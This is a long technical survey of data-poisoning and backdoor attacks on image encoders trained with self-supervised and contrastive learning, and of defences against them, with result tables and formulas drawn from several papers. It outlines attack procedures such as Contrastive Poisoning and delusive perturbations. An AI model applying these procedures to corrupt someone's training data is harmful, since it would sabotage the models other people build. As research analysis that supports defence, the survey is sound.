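Most backdoor attacks change images as well as labels. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), Huang, Li and colleagues noticed that ordinary supervised training gathers images with a trigger into a separate cluster in feature space, which the network then associates with the attacker's target class. After SimCLR training on the same images without labels, the poisoned images lay near other images of their true class. An image of a dog with a trigger patch and the label "cat" then looks like an ordinary labelling mistake.

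Their defence has three stages:

1. Train the encoder with SimCLR on all the images, ignoring the labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a classifier on all the labels, using a loss designed for noisy labels. Keep the labels of the half of the examples that the classifier fits best.
3. Discard the other labels, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves with a semi-supervised method.

Huang and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 against attackers who poisoned 5% of the images and changed their labels. They also tested it against the label-consistent attack, which poisons 2.5% of the images, all from the target class, and leaves their labels correct. This attack first perturbs the images to make them harder to classify, so that the network relies on the trigger instead. Attack success is the share of test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class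 when they contain the trigger.

| Attack | Labels | Success, no defence | Success, defended | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets (small patch) | Changed | 100% | 0.96% | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| Blended (faint overlay) | Changed | 98.3% | 1.73% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | Changed | 98.6% | 0.39% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Label-consistent, smaller perturbation | Correct | 99.3% | 0.01% | 94.9% | 89.7% |
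| Label-consistent, larger perturbation | Correct | 99.2% | 0.34% | 94.8% | 91.5% |

The self-supervised first stage is essential. When Huang and colleagues replaced the SimCLR encoder with a supervised one and kept the rest of the defence, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. With the SimCLR encoder and an ordinary classifier, but no filtering or fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded 5% to 12% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was only about 82%. The later stages removed most of the remaining backdoor and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

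The result for the label-consistent attack is more surprising, because there are no wrong labels to filter out. Huang and colleagues suggest that SimCLR's strong augmentations damage the trigger, so the encoder doesn't learn to represent it and the classifier can't connect it to the target class. But this attack was designed for supervised learning. Huang and colleagues also tried a trigger optimised to make poisoned images cluster in a self-supervised encoder, and it succeeded only 1.0% of the time. They had tuned it on one trained encoder, and it probably lost its effect when the defender trained a new one.

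Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, retested the defence with more poisoned images under otherwise similar conditions. It held up well, with an average attack success rate of 1.34% across four attacks. But they found that it fails when the poisoned images still form a cluster after self-supervised training, as they did in the Dynamic attack, which gives each image a different trigger. It was also weaker when some images of the target class carried the trigger. The defence therefore depends on the encoder ignoring the trigger, and other researchers have since planted backdoors that survive training without labels.

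### Contrastive learning with labels

Some contrastive learning uses labels. In supervised contrastive learning, the encoder learns to give similar features to examples with the same label, so a wrong label affects the encoder from the start.

Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, compared supervised contrastive learning with ordinary supervised learning on a radar system that recognises six hand movements, such as pushing and pulling. With correct labels, the contrastive system was 97.9% accurate and the ordinary one 96.4%. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, both fell to around 70%, and the contrastive system's accuracy fell faster as the share of flipped labels grew. Supervised contrastive learning pairs examples that share a label, which multiplies the errors. If a fifth of the labels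 in six equal classes are wrong at random, about 35% of those pairs really show different movements.

The method begins with a few rounds of contrastive learning without labels. It then compares each recording's label with those of the 250 recordings that have the most similar features, and uses the agreement to decide which labels are reliable. Supervised contrastive learning starts after this step, on pairs judged reliable. Accuracy stayed above 90% with 40% of the labels flipped, whichever way the attacker flipped them.

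Singha and colleagues also compared random flips with patterned ones, such as relabelling pushes as pulls. Random flips did the most damage to the undefended systems, but patterned flips did more damage to the defended one. This is consistent with the limit from Xue and colleagues, since a defence that relies on the most common label among similar examples works less well when the wrong labels match. Even the patterned attackers chose only which classes to confuse and didn't search for the most damaging individual recordings, so the results may overstate how well the defence works.

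### Poisoning the last stage

Even if the encoder is clean and frozen, an attacker can still poison the labelled examples that train the final classifier. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* shows that this can work without any wrong labels. In its experiments, the attacker knows the training data, the encoder's weights and the training procedure, and adds poisoned images to the labelled set.

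The strongest practical attack begins by working out weights ŵ that would make the linear classifier perform badly. It then looks for poisoned features ζ that would lead training to settle on those weights. Training stops where the gradient of the loss is zero, so the clean and poisoned examples have to cancel out:

$$\nabla_w\, \ell(f(\mu);\hat{w}) + \nabla_w\, \ell(\zeta;\hat{w}) = 0$$

Here f(μ) stands for the features of the clean images. Finally, the attacker alters real images, keeping them similar to the originals, until the encoder gives them features close to ζ. Each image keeps its original label.

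The last step is the hardest. On CIFAR-10, with a SimCLR encoder trained on the same images and poison equal to 3% of the training set, inserting the features directly would cut accuracy from 89.7% to 53.1%. With altered images that had to look like real ones, accuracy fell only to 83.4%. With an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy dropped more, from 93.0% to 71.5%. But about 12% of those poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values, and removing them raised accuracy to 85.8%.

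The certificates that Liu and colleagues obtained with CLIP cover poisoning at this stage, up to a limited number of examples. A frozen encoder also weakens attacks that perturb every labelled image. One such attack, error-minimising noise, adds a slight pattern to each image so that a network learns the label from the pattern instead of the content. It cut the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 19.9%. The same method cut accuracy only from 89.7% to 82.2% when it targeted a linear classifier on frozen SimCLR features, though the encoder in that test had learned from clean images.

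## Why small changes to inputs mislead a learner, and the first test without human labels

The proofs about flipped labels assume that the encoder learned from trustworthy images. In *Provable Defense Against Delusive Poisoning* (2021), later renamed *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues let an attacker alter the pretraining images instead. This appears to be the first such experiment on self-supervised learning. Most of the paper is about supervised learning, but its theory carries over almost unchanged to rotation prediction because that is also a classification task.

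### An attacker who keeps every label correct

The attacker may alter every training input within the perturbation budget ε but must keep every label, so rechecking the labels won't expose the attack. Filtering doesn't help much either, because if the attacker has altered every input, removing the poisoned ones leaves nothing to train on.

Write D for the distribution of clean examples, D̂ for the poisoned version, and R(f, D) for the average loss of a classifier f on D. The attacker's problem is then

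$$\max_{\hat D \in B(D,\epsilon)} R(f_{\hat D}, D) \quad\text{where}\quad f_{\hat D} = \arg\min_f R(f,\hat D)$$

The ∞-Wasserstein ball B(D, ε) contains every distribution obtained from D by moving each input by at most ε and keeping its label. The engineer trains the classifier that does best on the poisoned data D̂, and the attacker chooses D̂ from this ball to make that classifier do as badly as possible on clean data. Finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation because each candidate D̂ requires training another classifier.

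### One strong feature and thousands of weak ones

To explain why tiny changes can do so much harm, Tao and colleagues use an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally common. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1 = y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_i = \eta\,y + \text{noise} \quad (i = 2,\dots,d+1)$$

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each number, so each class forms one bell-shaped cloud. The first number is the strong feature, and the other d are weak features of size η. Suppose η is 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the strong feature gives the right class 84.1% of the time, while the sign of one weak feature gives it only 50.4% of the time. But the sign of the sum of 10,000 weak features gives the right class as often as the strong feature does.

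The best classifier adds up all the features, weights each by its average size, and takes the sign of the total:

$$s(x) = x_1 + \eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

For an example of class +1, the average of this score is 1 + dη², which is 2 when d is 10,000. The score's variance is also 2, so its average lies 1.41 standard deviations above zero and the classifier is right 92.1% of the time.

An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.02, one-fiftieth of the noise, can reverse the weak features by subtracting 0.02y from each, which changes their average from 0.01y to −0.01y. A classifier trained on the result gives the weak features negative weights. It is still 92.1% accurate on the poisoned data, so testing it on held-out examples from the same source doesn't reveal the problem. On clean data, the strong feature adds 1 to the average score and the weak features subtract 1, so the classifier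 is right 50% of the time.

The attacker can also exaggerate the weak features by adding 0.02y to each, which triples their average size. The classifier then gives them the right sign but too much weight. On clean data, the average score is 4 and the variance is 10, which gives an accuracy of 89.7%.

Tao and colleagues give accuracy formulas for all these cases and for the classifiers produced by adversarial training, their proposed defence. The table shows the resulting accuracies on clean data for three values of d.

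| Weak features (d) | Trained on clean data | Reversed | Exaggerated | Reversed, with defence | Exaggerated, with defence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 85.3% | 80.5% | 82.7% | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 89.7% | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 40,000 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 98.4% | 84.1% | 98.7% |

With 40,000 weak features, reversal pushes accuracy far below chance, because the weak features outweigh the strong one by four to one and all point the wrong way. Without tampering, the same features would have raised accuracy to 98.7%. Exaggeration does much less harm. With these values of η and the noise, it never lowers accuracy by more than about 3.5 points, however many weak features there are. Tao and colleagues prove that both attacks always reduce accuracy and that reversal always reduces it more.

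The comparison with images is loose, but it explains why limiting the change to each pixel may not limit the damage. An image contains thousands of numbers, and a classifier can combine faint patterns across all of them. An attacker who shifts all the numbers in a coordinated way can overturn that evidence without visibly changing the picture.

### Training on the worst nearby input

Adversarial training began as a defence against tampering with test inputs. Instead of minimising the loss on each training example, the program minimises the highest loss that any input within distance ε of it would produce. The average of these highest losses is the adversarial risk:

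$$R_{\text{adv}}(f, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \ell(f(x'),y)\right]$$

In practice the program approximates the maximum. Tao and colleagues start from a random point within the budget and take seven small steps that increase the loss, returning to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. They then update the network on the altered image. Because of the extra steps, each update takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one.

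Their first theorem says that for any classifier f, and any poisoned distribution D̂ that the attacker can make within the budget,

$$R(f, D) \le R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat D)$$

The adversarial risk on the poisoned data is an upper bound on the ordinary risk on the clean data. If the attacker moved a clean input by at most ε, a search for the worst input within ε of the poisoned one includes the clean input. The highest loss in that search is therefore at least the loss on the clean input. Averaging over all examples gives the bound. The engineer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned or how.

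The artificial problem with 10,000 weak features illustrates the theorem. The classifier trained on reversed features has an error rate of 7.9% on the poisoned data and 50% on clean data. If every feature may move by 0.02 in the worst direction, the classifier's score can fall by 0.02 × (1 + 10,000 × 0.01) = 2.02, slightly more than its average of 2. Its worst-case error on the poisoned data is therefore 50.6%, just above its 50% error on clean data. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a worst-case error of 16.4% on the poisoned data, so adversarial training selects it, and its error on clean data is 15.9%.

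Adversarial training gives the reversed features no weight because a shift of 0.02 is enough to change their direction again. This removes the attack's effect but also discards the real information in the weak features, so accuracy stays at 84.1% however many there are. When the attacker has exaggerated the features instead, the worst shift cuts their average size from 0.03 to its true value of 0.01, and adversarial training recovers almost exactly the classifier that clean data would have produced. Tao and colleagues prove that the defence improves accuracy in both cases when η is below 1/3, but their proof covers only linear classifiers.

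The guarantee holds only if the engineer's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. If the engineer's budget were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the misled classifier would have a worst-case error of 24.2% on the poisoned data, less than half its true error on clean data, so the figure would no longer be an upper limit. A budget of zero is ordinary training. If the budget is larger than necessary, the theorem still holds, but the limit is looser and the network may discard features it could have used.

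The theorem doesn't guarantee that adversarial training will find a classifier with low adversarial risk. If the lowest risk the training can reach is 40%, that is the best the engineer can guarantee. The theorem also applies to whole distributions, while a real training set is a finite sample, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on the network generalising from that sample.

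### Six attacks on labelled images

Tao and colleagues then tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, all of which perturbed every training image and kept its correct label. An earlier group had designed one of them, L2C, which trains a second network to generate the perturbations. The other five are much simpler:

- **Adversarial:** Perturb each image so that a classifier trained on clean data assigns it to a particular wrong class. All images with the same label get the same wrong class.
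- **Hypocritical:** Perturb each image so that the classifier finds its correct class easier to recognise.
- **Universal adversarial:** Do the same as the adversarial attack, but with one pattern for all the images of a class.
- **Universal hypocritical:** Do the same as the hypocritical attack, again with one pattern per class.
- **Universal random:** Choose a random pattern for each class and add it to every image of that class.

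The adversarial attack resembles reversing the weak features, and the hypocritical attack resembles exaggerating them. The random patterns are unrelated to the classes until the attacker pairs them with classes. Generating the patterns took about six seconds, while L2C took more than five days of computation.

With changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the attacks cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 94.6% to between 9.4% and 61.4%. Adversarial training on the same poisoned images brought it back to between 82.8% and 86.7%. Most of the remaining gap comes from adversarial training itself, which reached only 85.2% on clean images. Adding random noise to the training images instead, within the same limit, raised accuracy by about 2 points or less against five of the attacks, and from 10.1% to 27.6% against the random patterns.

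The hypocritical attack did the least damage, as the artificial problem would suggest. But the universal hypocritical attack reduced accuracy to 13.6%, a much larger drop than exaggeration could cause in the artificial problem, and random patterns were just as effective. The classifier in the artificial problem uses all the available evidence optimally, whereas networks trained by gradient descent often rely on an easy feature and neglect others that are equally useful. Tao and colleagues suggest that when the attacker added a fixed pattern for each class, the network relied almost entirely on these patterns, which would be called shortcuts in self-supervised learning, even though the pictures still contained everything it needed.

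Whether a network takes the shortcut can depend on its design. In a related test with a smaller budget, random patterns reduced a ResNet-18 to 11.0% accuracy, while a DenseNet-121, whose layers are arranged differently, reached 93.4%, compared with 93.5% on clean data. The other attacks did harm the DenseNet, even though Tao and colleagues had computed them with another network, so an attacker may not need to know which network the victim will train.

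Adversarial training also has to cover the part of the input that contains the shortcut. Tao and colleagues showed this with images that stacked a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 picture. Every car came with a 0 and every truck with a 1. Ordinary networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignore the vehicle, so their accuracy fell to about 49% when the digits were random. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the networks still relied on the digits. When Tao and colleagues allowed any change to the digit and none to the vehicle, accuracy with random digits rose to between 88.6% and 91.2%. But they knew where the shortcut was, and the victim of an attack normally wouldn't.

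A defender sometimes does best with a smaller budget than the attacker's, although the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. When the attacker's perturbations had a total size of 0.5, the defender's best budget was about 0.25 against the two attacks that perturbed each image separately, and about 0.4 against the universal adversarial and hypocritical patterns. A budget of 0.1 removed most of the effect of random patterns.

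Adversarial training works against these attacks, but not against all poisoning. Tao and colleagues cite experiments by others in which it made backdoor attacks stronger.

### The same attacks on rotation prediction

Tao and colleagues also used the five simple attacks to poison CIFAR-10 for rotation prediction. They trained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned data, then trained a linear classifier on its features using clean, correctly labelled images.

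The attacker could change each image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 8 in the other supervised test. The attacker can also concentrate the change in a few pixels.

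Tao and colleagues show the rotation results only in a bar chart in their supplement. The table gives the chart's values alongside those for a supervised ResNet-18 at the same budget. "Angle" is the accuracy of rotation prediction, and "probe" is the accuracy of the linear classifier on the ten image classes, both on clean test images. "AT" means adversarial training.

| Perturbation | Supervised | Supervised, AT | Angle | Angle, AT | Probe | Probe, AT |
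|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.8% | – | 95.0% | – | 64.5% | – |
| Adversarial | 38.4% | 89.0% | 59.4% | 89.2% | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Hypocritical | 76.0% | 91.1% | 72.5% | 89.9% | 49.8% | 66.9% |
| Universal adversarial | 15.8% | 90.5% | 25.3% | 90.4% | 20.0% | 67.4% |
| Universal hypocritical | 24.4% | 89.5% | 29.1% | 90.5% | 28.7% | 66.2% |
| Universal random | 11.0% | 89.5% | 26.1% | 89.8% | 14.0% | 66.0% |

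The three universal attacks reduced the network's accuracy at predicting the angle to near 25%, the level expected from random guessing. Tao and colleagues write that the attacks "largely hijacked" the pretext task. The attacks also made the features less useful. With random patterns, the linear classifier was 14.0% accurate, when guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The classifier's own training images and labels were all clean, so the damage must have come from the encoder.

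Removing the human labels therefore did not remove the weakness. The training program supplies the angle, but in the pretext task the network learns to predict it just as a supervised network learns to predict a label such as "frog". If a faint pattern goes with each angle, the network can lower its loss by recognising the pattern instead of learning what an upright frog looks like. Gidaris and colleagues had chosen quarter turns because they leave no traces in the pixels that would reveal the angle, but the attack adds such traces.

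It is harder to judge whether rotation prediction resists poisoning better than supervised learning does. The linear classifier's accuracy fell by 15 to 51 points and the supervised network's by 19 to 84, but the supervised network started with much higher accuracy. It also had no clean images to train on, while the linear classifier had a clean training set. The perturbations followed image classes for the supervised network and rotation angles for rotation prediction. Without a result for an untrained encoder, we also can't tell whether pretraining on the poisoned images was worse than no pretraining.

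Tao and colleagues ran each experiment in the paper once. They later published averages over repeated runs for the supervised attacks, with standard deviations of up to 3.0 points for ordinary training and less than 0.5 for adversarial training. If rotation prediction varies by a similar amount, chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 15 points or more.

### Whether the attacker needs to know the angle

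All five attacks depend on each example's label. The random attack, for instance, adds the same pattern to every example with a given label and uses a different pattern for each label. In rotation prediction, the label is the angle of rotation, which doesn't exist until the training program turns the image. Applying the attacks exactly as Tao and colleagues define them would mean turning each image before adding the perturbation for that angle.

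Tao and colleagues don't say whether they did this, only that they perturbed the training data for the pretext task. The sample images from this experiment all have the label 0°, which is consistent with either order, and the instructions for their code cover only the supervised experiments.

If the perturbations were added after the rotation, the attacker controlled a step that the learner normally carries out. Someone who uploads pictures to a website can't do that without access to the training program or a victim who downloads a dataset of already rotated images. In that case, the results would show that rotation prediction is vulnerable to planted patterns, but would probably overstate what an attacker could achieve by only editing images before they are rotated.

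Editing upright images might still be enough for some of the attacks. Suppose an attacker adds the same random pattern to every image before training. When the program turns an image, the pattern turns with it, so the pattern has a different orientation at each of the four angles. The network can then use that orientation as a shortcut to predict the angle, much as it could use a small arrow in the corner. The attacker doesn't need to know which angle the program will choose.

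For random patterns, it should make little difference whether the perturbation comes before or after the turn. A random pattern after a quarter turn looks like an unrelated random pattern, so the training data would be almost the same as if the attacker had chosen four patterns separately. The adversarial attack would be harder to carry out on upright images, because a single perturbation would have to push the network towards a different wrong angle after each of the four turns, within the same budget. If Tao and colleagues perturbed the images after turning them, they avoided this difficulty.

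In either case, the attacker altered every image. If many images had been clean, the network could not have used the attacker's pattern as a shortcut to predict their angles. In a supervised test on house numbers from street photographs, Tao and colleagues found that adding clean examples to a fully poisoned training set raised accuracy, and that adding more raised it further. They did not repeat the test with rotation prediction, so their results do not show what share of the images an attacker would need to alter in that setting.

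### Recovering the angle and recovering the features

Adversarial training also worked well here, bringing angle prediction back to about 90%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary training on clean images. The linear classifier reached 66.0% to 67.4%, slightly above its 64.5% after ordinary training on clean images.

The theorem explains only the first of these improvements. In rotation prediction, x is a rotated image, y is its angle and f is a network that predicts the angle. If the defender's budget is large enough, adversarial risk on the poisoned images therefore bounds the error in predicting angles on clean images. It does not bound the error of a classifier that later uses the network's features to tell frogs from ships, because the inequality does not include the image classes.

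Higher accuracy at predicting angles did not always mean better features. Compared with ordinary training on clean images, adversarial training produced a network that was worse at predicting angles but had slightly better features. Among the undefended networks, those trained with random patterns and with universal adversarial patterns predicted angles about equally well (26.1% and 25.3%), but their features gave 14.0% and 20.0% accuracy, respectively.

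Tao and colleagues did not apply adversarial training to clean images in the rotation experiment, so the gain of 1.5 to 2.9 points may come from adversarial training itself. Other researchers had already suggested that it produces features that transfer better to new tasks. The gain is also based on a comparison with a single run on clean images, so it is much less certain than the recovery from the attacks.

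Tao and colleagues recommended testing other self-supervised methods next. Their attacks don't apply directly to contrastive learning, because it has no fixed set of answers like the four angles, and its augmentations alter any added pattern before the encoder receives it. An attacker has to find perturbations that survive those changes and make the matching task easy. Adversarial training needs a contrastive loss instead of a label-based one.

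## Contrastive Poisoning: perturbations aimed at the training objective

The rotation experiment tested only one pretext task, and *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (2021) still called it an open question how to poison pretraining data so that classifiers built on the encoder would be inaccurate. In 2022, He and colleagues gave an answer for contrastive learning with their Contrastive Poisoning attack. The attacker edits only the stored images, before any augmentation, so the order of steps is clear, as it was not in the rotation experiment.

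### Attacks built for supervised learning

He and colleagues first tested two existing attacks on CIFAR-10. One was adversarial poisoning, which resembles the adversarial attack that Tao and colleagues used on labelled images. The other was unlearnable examples, which are images with error-minimising noise whose faint patterns reveal the label. Both attacks changed every training image by at most 8/255 per pixel.

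The table gives accuracy on clean test images. MoCo and BYOL are widely used methods related to SimCLR. For all three, the encoder was trained on the poisoned images, and then a linear probe was trained on clean, correctly labelled ones.

| Training images | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | – | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Random noise | – | 90.4% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
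| Adversarial poisoning | 8.7% | 81.5% | 80.3% | 78.6% |
| Unlearnable examples | 19.9% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 91.6% |

These results are the best experimental evidence that training without labels protects against some perturbed inputs, not just flipped labels. SimCLR lost less accuracy to unlearnable examples than to random noise of the same maximum size. Adversarial poisoning lowered the three methods' accuracy by 10 to 14 points, but it pushed the supervised network's accuracy below chance.

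Accuracy depends on whether the probe is trained on clean images. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) found that SimCLR's accuracy under adversarial poisoning was 48.4% when the probe was also trained on poisoned images, and higher when they trained a new probe on clean ones. So the encoder had kept useful information about clean images, but a probe trained only on poisoned ones couldn't use it. Someone who pretrains on poisoned images without labels therefore still needs some clean labelled images to get the full benefit.

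He et al. attribute the failure of the older attacks to the way their perturbations cluster. Images of the same class get similar patterns, so a supervised network can classify them by pattern alone. SimCLR, however, has to match each view to the other view of the same image. In a batch of 512 images from ten classes, a view has 1,023 candidate partners, about 100 of them from the same class, so a class pattern narrows the search without identifying the right partner.

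Augmentation is probably another reason. Supervised training usually crops and flips images only slightly, while contrastive training also changes their colours and sometimes turns them grey, which can destroy a faint pattern. Wang, Zhu and Gao tested this by generating error-minimising noise with a supervised network while gradually strengthening the augmentations. The noise left SimCLR's accuracy at 83.5% with the weakest setting and 52.4% with the setting they chose, although the attack still used class labels and a supervised loss. They trained the probe on poisoned images, so not all of that drop reflects damage to the encoder. Still, a perturbation organised by class can affect a learner that ignores classes.

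### Making the task too easy

Contrastive Poisoning doesn't try to make training fail. It looks for perturbations that make the contrastive loss easy to lower, so that the encoder does well on its task without learning much about the pictures. In symbols, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta,\;\|\delta(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta(x_i)\}\big)\Big]$$

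where $f_\theta$ is an encoder with weights θ, $\delta(x)$ is the perturbation added to image x, and $L_{\text{CL}}$ is the contrastive loss on a batch. Encoder and perturbations are both chosen to make the same number small. Tao and colleagues had described an attacker who maximises the error on clean data. That error doesn't appear in this formula at all, and the harm to clean accuracy is a side effect of the shortcut.

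For the version with a separate perturbation for each image, the procedure on CIFAR-10 is:

1. Train the encoder for 100 steps on the perturbed images.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and take 100 batches of images. For each batch, adjust the perturbations in five small steps that lower the loss, cutting back any change that exceeds 8/255.
3. Repeat both steps 600 times, then discard the encoder and release the images.

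The victim later trains a new encoder on the released images. Making the perturbations took 8 to 12 hours on four GPUs, about as long as the victim's training.

The attacker also has to allow for augmentation. If a perturbation raises a pixel's red value by 8 levels and lowers its green value by 4, converting the image to grey almost removes the change. The usual conversion multiplies red by 0.299 and green by 0.587, so the grey value changes by only 0.04 levels. He and colleagues avoid such perturbations by treating each augmentation as a formula that they can differentiate. When the program crops, recolours and compares two views, it can trace the loss back through those operations to calculate how each pixel of the original image affected it. Over many random augmentations, this favours patterns that survive most of them.

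MoCo and BYOL add a complication, because each keeps two copies of the encoder. Gradient descent trains one copy. The other, called the momentum encoder, follows it slowly. After every step, its weights ξ move a little towards the trained weights θ:

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

In these experiments, the momentum coefficient m was 0.99 for MoCo and 0.999 for BYOL, so the influence of old weights halves in about 69 and 693 steps respectively. The two views of an image go through different copies of the network, and training makes the outputs match. MoCo also uses other images as negative examples. BYOL does not, but He and colleagues count both as contrastive methods.

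Ordinary training sends no gradients back through the momentum encoder. An attacker who does the same ignores half of the perturbation's effect, because both views contain the perturbation. He et al. therefore backpropagate the loss through both encoders. With a separate perturbation for each image, this lowered MoCo's accuracy from 74.8% to 55.1% and BYOL's from 79.9% to 59.6%.

Another version of the attack adds the same perturbation to every image in a class. It is quicker to optimise because all the images in the class contribute to one pattern. But the attacker needs labels to group the images by class, even if the victim never uses any.

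### Accuracy after poisoning

In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned every image and used the same contrastive method as the victim. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 127,000 training images.

| Dataset and method | Clean | One perturbation per image | One per class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 91.8% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MoCo | 91.8% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
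| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 92.2% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 63.6% | 19.9% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100, MoCo | 65.2% | 21.8% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 65.3% | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 69.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

These are large drops, and clean labelled images did not repair them. The features were still somewhat useful, since the probe was right almost half the time on ImageNet-100, where guessing would give 1%. BYOL's lowest scores came from the version of the attack that needs labels, so an attacker with only unlabelled images would have done slightly less damage to it.

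He and colleagues conclude that a momentum encoder gives some protection, because a perturbation has to make the views match through two different networks. The CIFAR-10 results fit this conclusion, but on CIFAR-100 MoCo's score fell almost as much as SimCLR's. When Wang, Zhu and Gao reran the attack on CIFAR-10, MoCo's lowest score was below SimCLR's. Given this evidence, I would be wary of choosing a method because it has a momentum encoder.

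An attacker may not know which method the victim will use. The next table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 when the two differed.

| Perturbations made with | SimCLR victim | MoCo victim | BYOL victim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimCLR, per image | 44.9% | 82.0% | 85.4% |
| MoCo, per image | 54.9% | 55.1% | 71.1% |
| BYOL, per image | 65.1% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| SimCLR, per class | 68.0% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
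| MoCo, per class | 60.9% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| BYOL, per class | 60.7% | 61.8% | 56.9% |

The strongest attack on SimCLR transferred badly to MoCo and BYOL, where it did less damage than adversarial poisoning, a method designed to attack supervised learning. Perturbations made with a momentum encoder transferred better, and perturbations shared by all examples in a class worked about equally well against all three methods.

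The shared perturbations also reduced a supervised network to about 10% accuracy, because each pattern identifies a class. Labelling the images would help the victim only against the per-image version, which Wang, Zhu and Gao found almost harmless to supervised learning.

Changing the network altered the perturbations' effect less than changing the training method did. Per-image perturbations made with a ResNet-18 cut SimCLR's accuracy from 92.8% to 49.1% when the network being trained was a larger ResNet-50, and from 93.5% to 48.4% when it was a DenseNet-121. Random patterns had little effect on the DenseNet in the supervised test by Tao and colleagues, but patterns optimised for this task did lower its accuracy.

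The damage also carried over to other datasets. With a SimCLR encoder pretrained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, a probe trained and tested on clean CIFAR-100 images scored 16.7%, compared with 47.2% for an encoder pretrained on clean images. On STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 43.1%. Accuracy fell less with an encoder pretrained on poisoned ImageNet-100 images, from 72.5% to 59.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.0% to 67.8% on STL-10. These results matter more for pretraining in practice than the scores on the poisoned dataset, because engineers usually want an encoder for their own tasks.

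### Views that match only when poisoned

To find out what the encoder had learned instead of the pictures' contents, He and colleagues separated two things that the contrastive loss rewards. The SimCLR loss for view i and its partner j can be rewritten as

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}{\tau} + \log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)$$

The first term falls when two views of one image have similar features (alignment). The second falls when the features of different images spread out (uniformity).

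He and colleagues tracked both during SimCLR training on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Alignment looked excellent on the poisoned images and poor on clean ones. They also measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the features of two views. It was always close to 0 for poisoned images but could be as large as 1, the distance between perpendicular vectors, for clean images.

The encoder learns to match views by the patterns the attacker added. Colour changes remove SimCLR's natural shortcut, the mix of colours in an image, but the attacker designs the patterns to survive these changes. A clean picture of a frog has no such pattern, so the encoder may give two crops of it quite different features.

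An idealised calculation shows why even a pattern shared by a whole class can work. It assumes a batch of 512 images in ten equal classes and a temperature of 0.5, as in the SimCLR experiments. If all similarities are zero, the loss is log 1,023, or 6.93. If the encoder responds only to the class patterns and gives all images of a class the same features, at right angles to those of the other classes, the loss falls to 5.42. If each image had its own recognisable pattern, with features at right angles to those of every other image, the loss would fall to 4.94. A class pattern thus provides about three-quarters of the reduction that individual patterns would, though it can't separate the images within a class.

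The measurements match this ordering. The alignment gap between poisoned and clean images was wider for the per-image attack, which also did more damage to SimCLR. Wang, Zhu and Gao compared 16 attacks and found that SimCLR accuracy was lower when the alignment gap was larger (correlation −0.82) and when the uniformity gap was larger (−0.88). Poor alignment is therefore unlikely to be the only problem. The encoder also spreads clean images out less than poisoned ones, which makes the clean images harder to tell apart.

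### The share of images an attacker needs

In all the results so far, the attacker has altered every image. He et al. also poisoned smaller shares of CIFAR-10 and compared the outcome with leaving the poisoned images out of training. The table gives SimCLR's accuracy.

| Share poisoned | Poisoned images left out | Per-image attack | Per-class attack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | – | 44.9% | 68.0% |
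| 90% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| 5% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.8% |

When the per-image attack poisoned 90% of the images, adding those 45,000 images to the 5,000 clean ones lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. The drop was 1.5 points at 50% and almost nothing at 20% or less, where the attack does little more than make the altered images useless for training. When images were poisoned per class, training on them always gave a better result than leaving them out.

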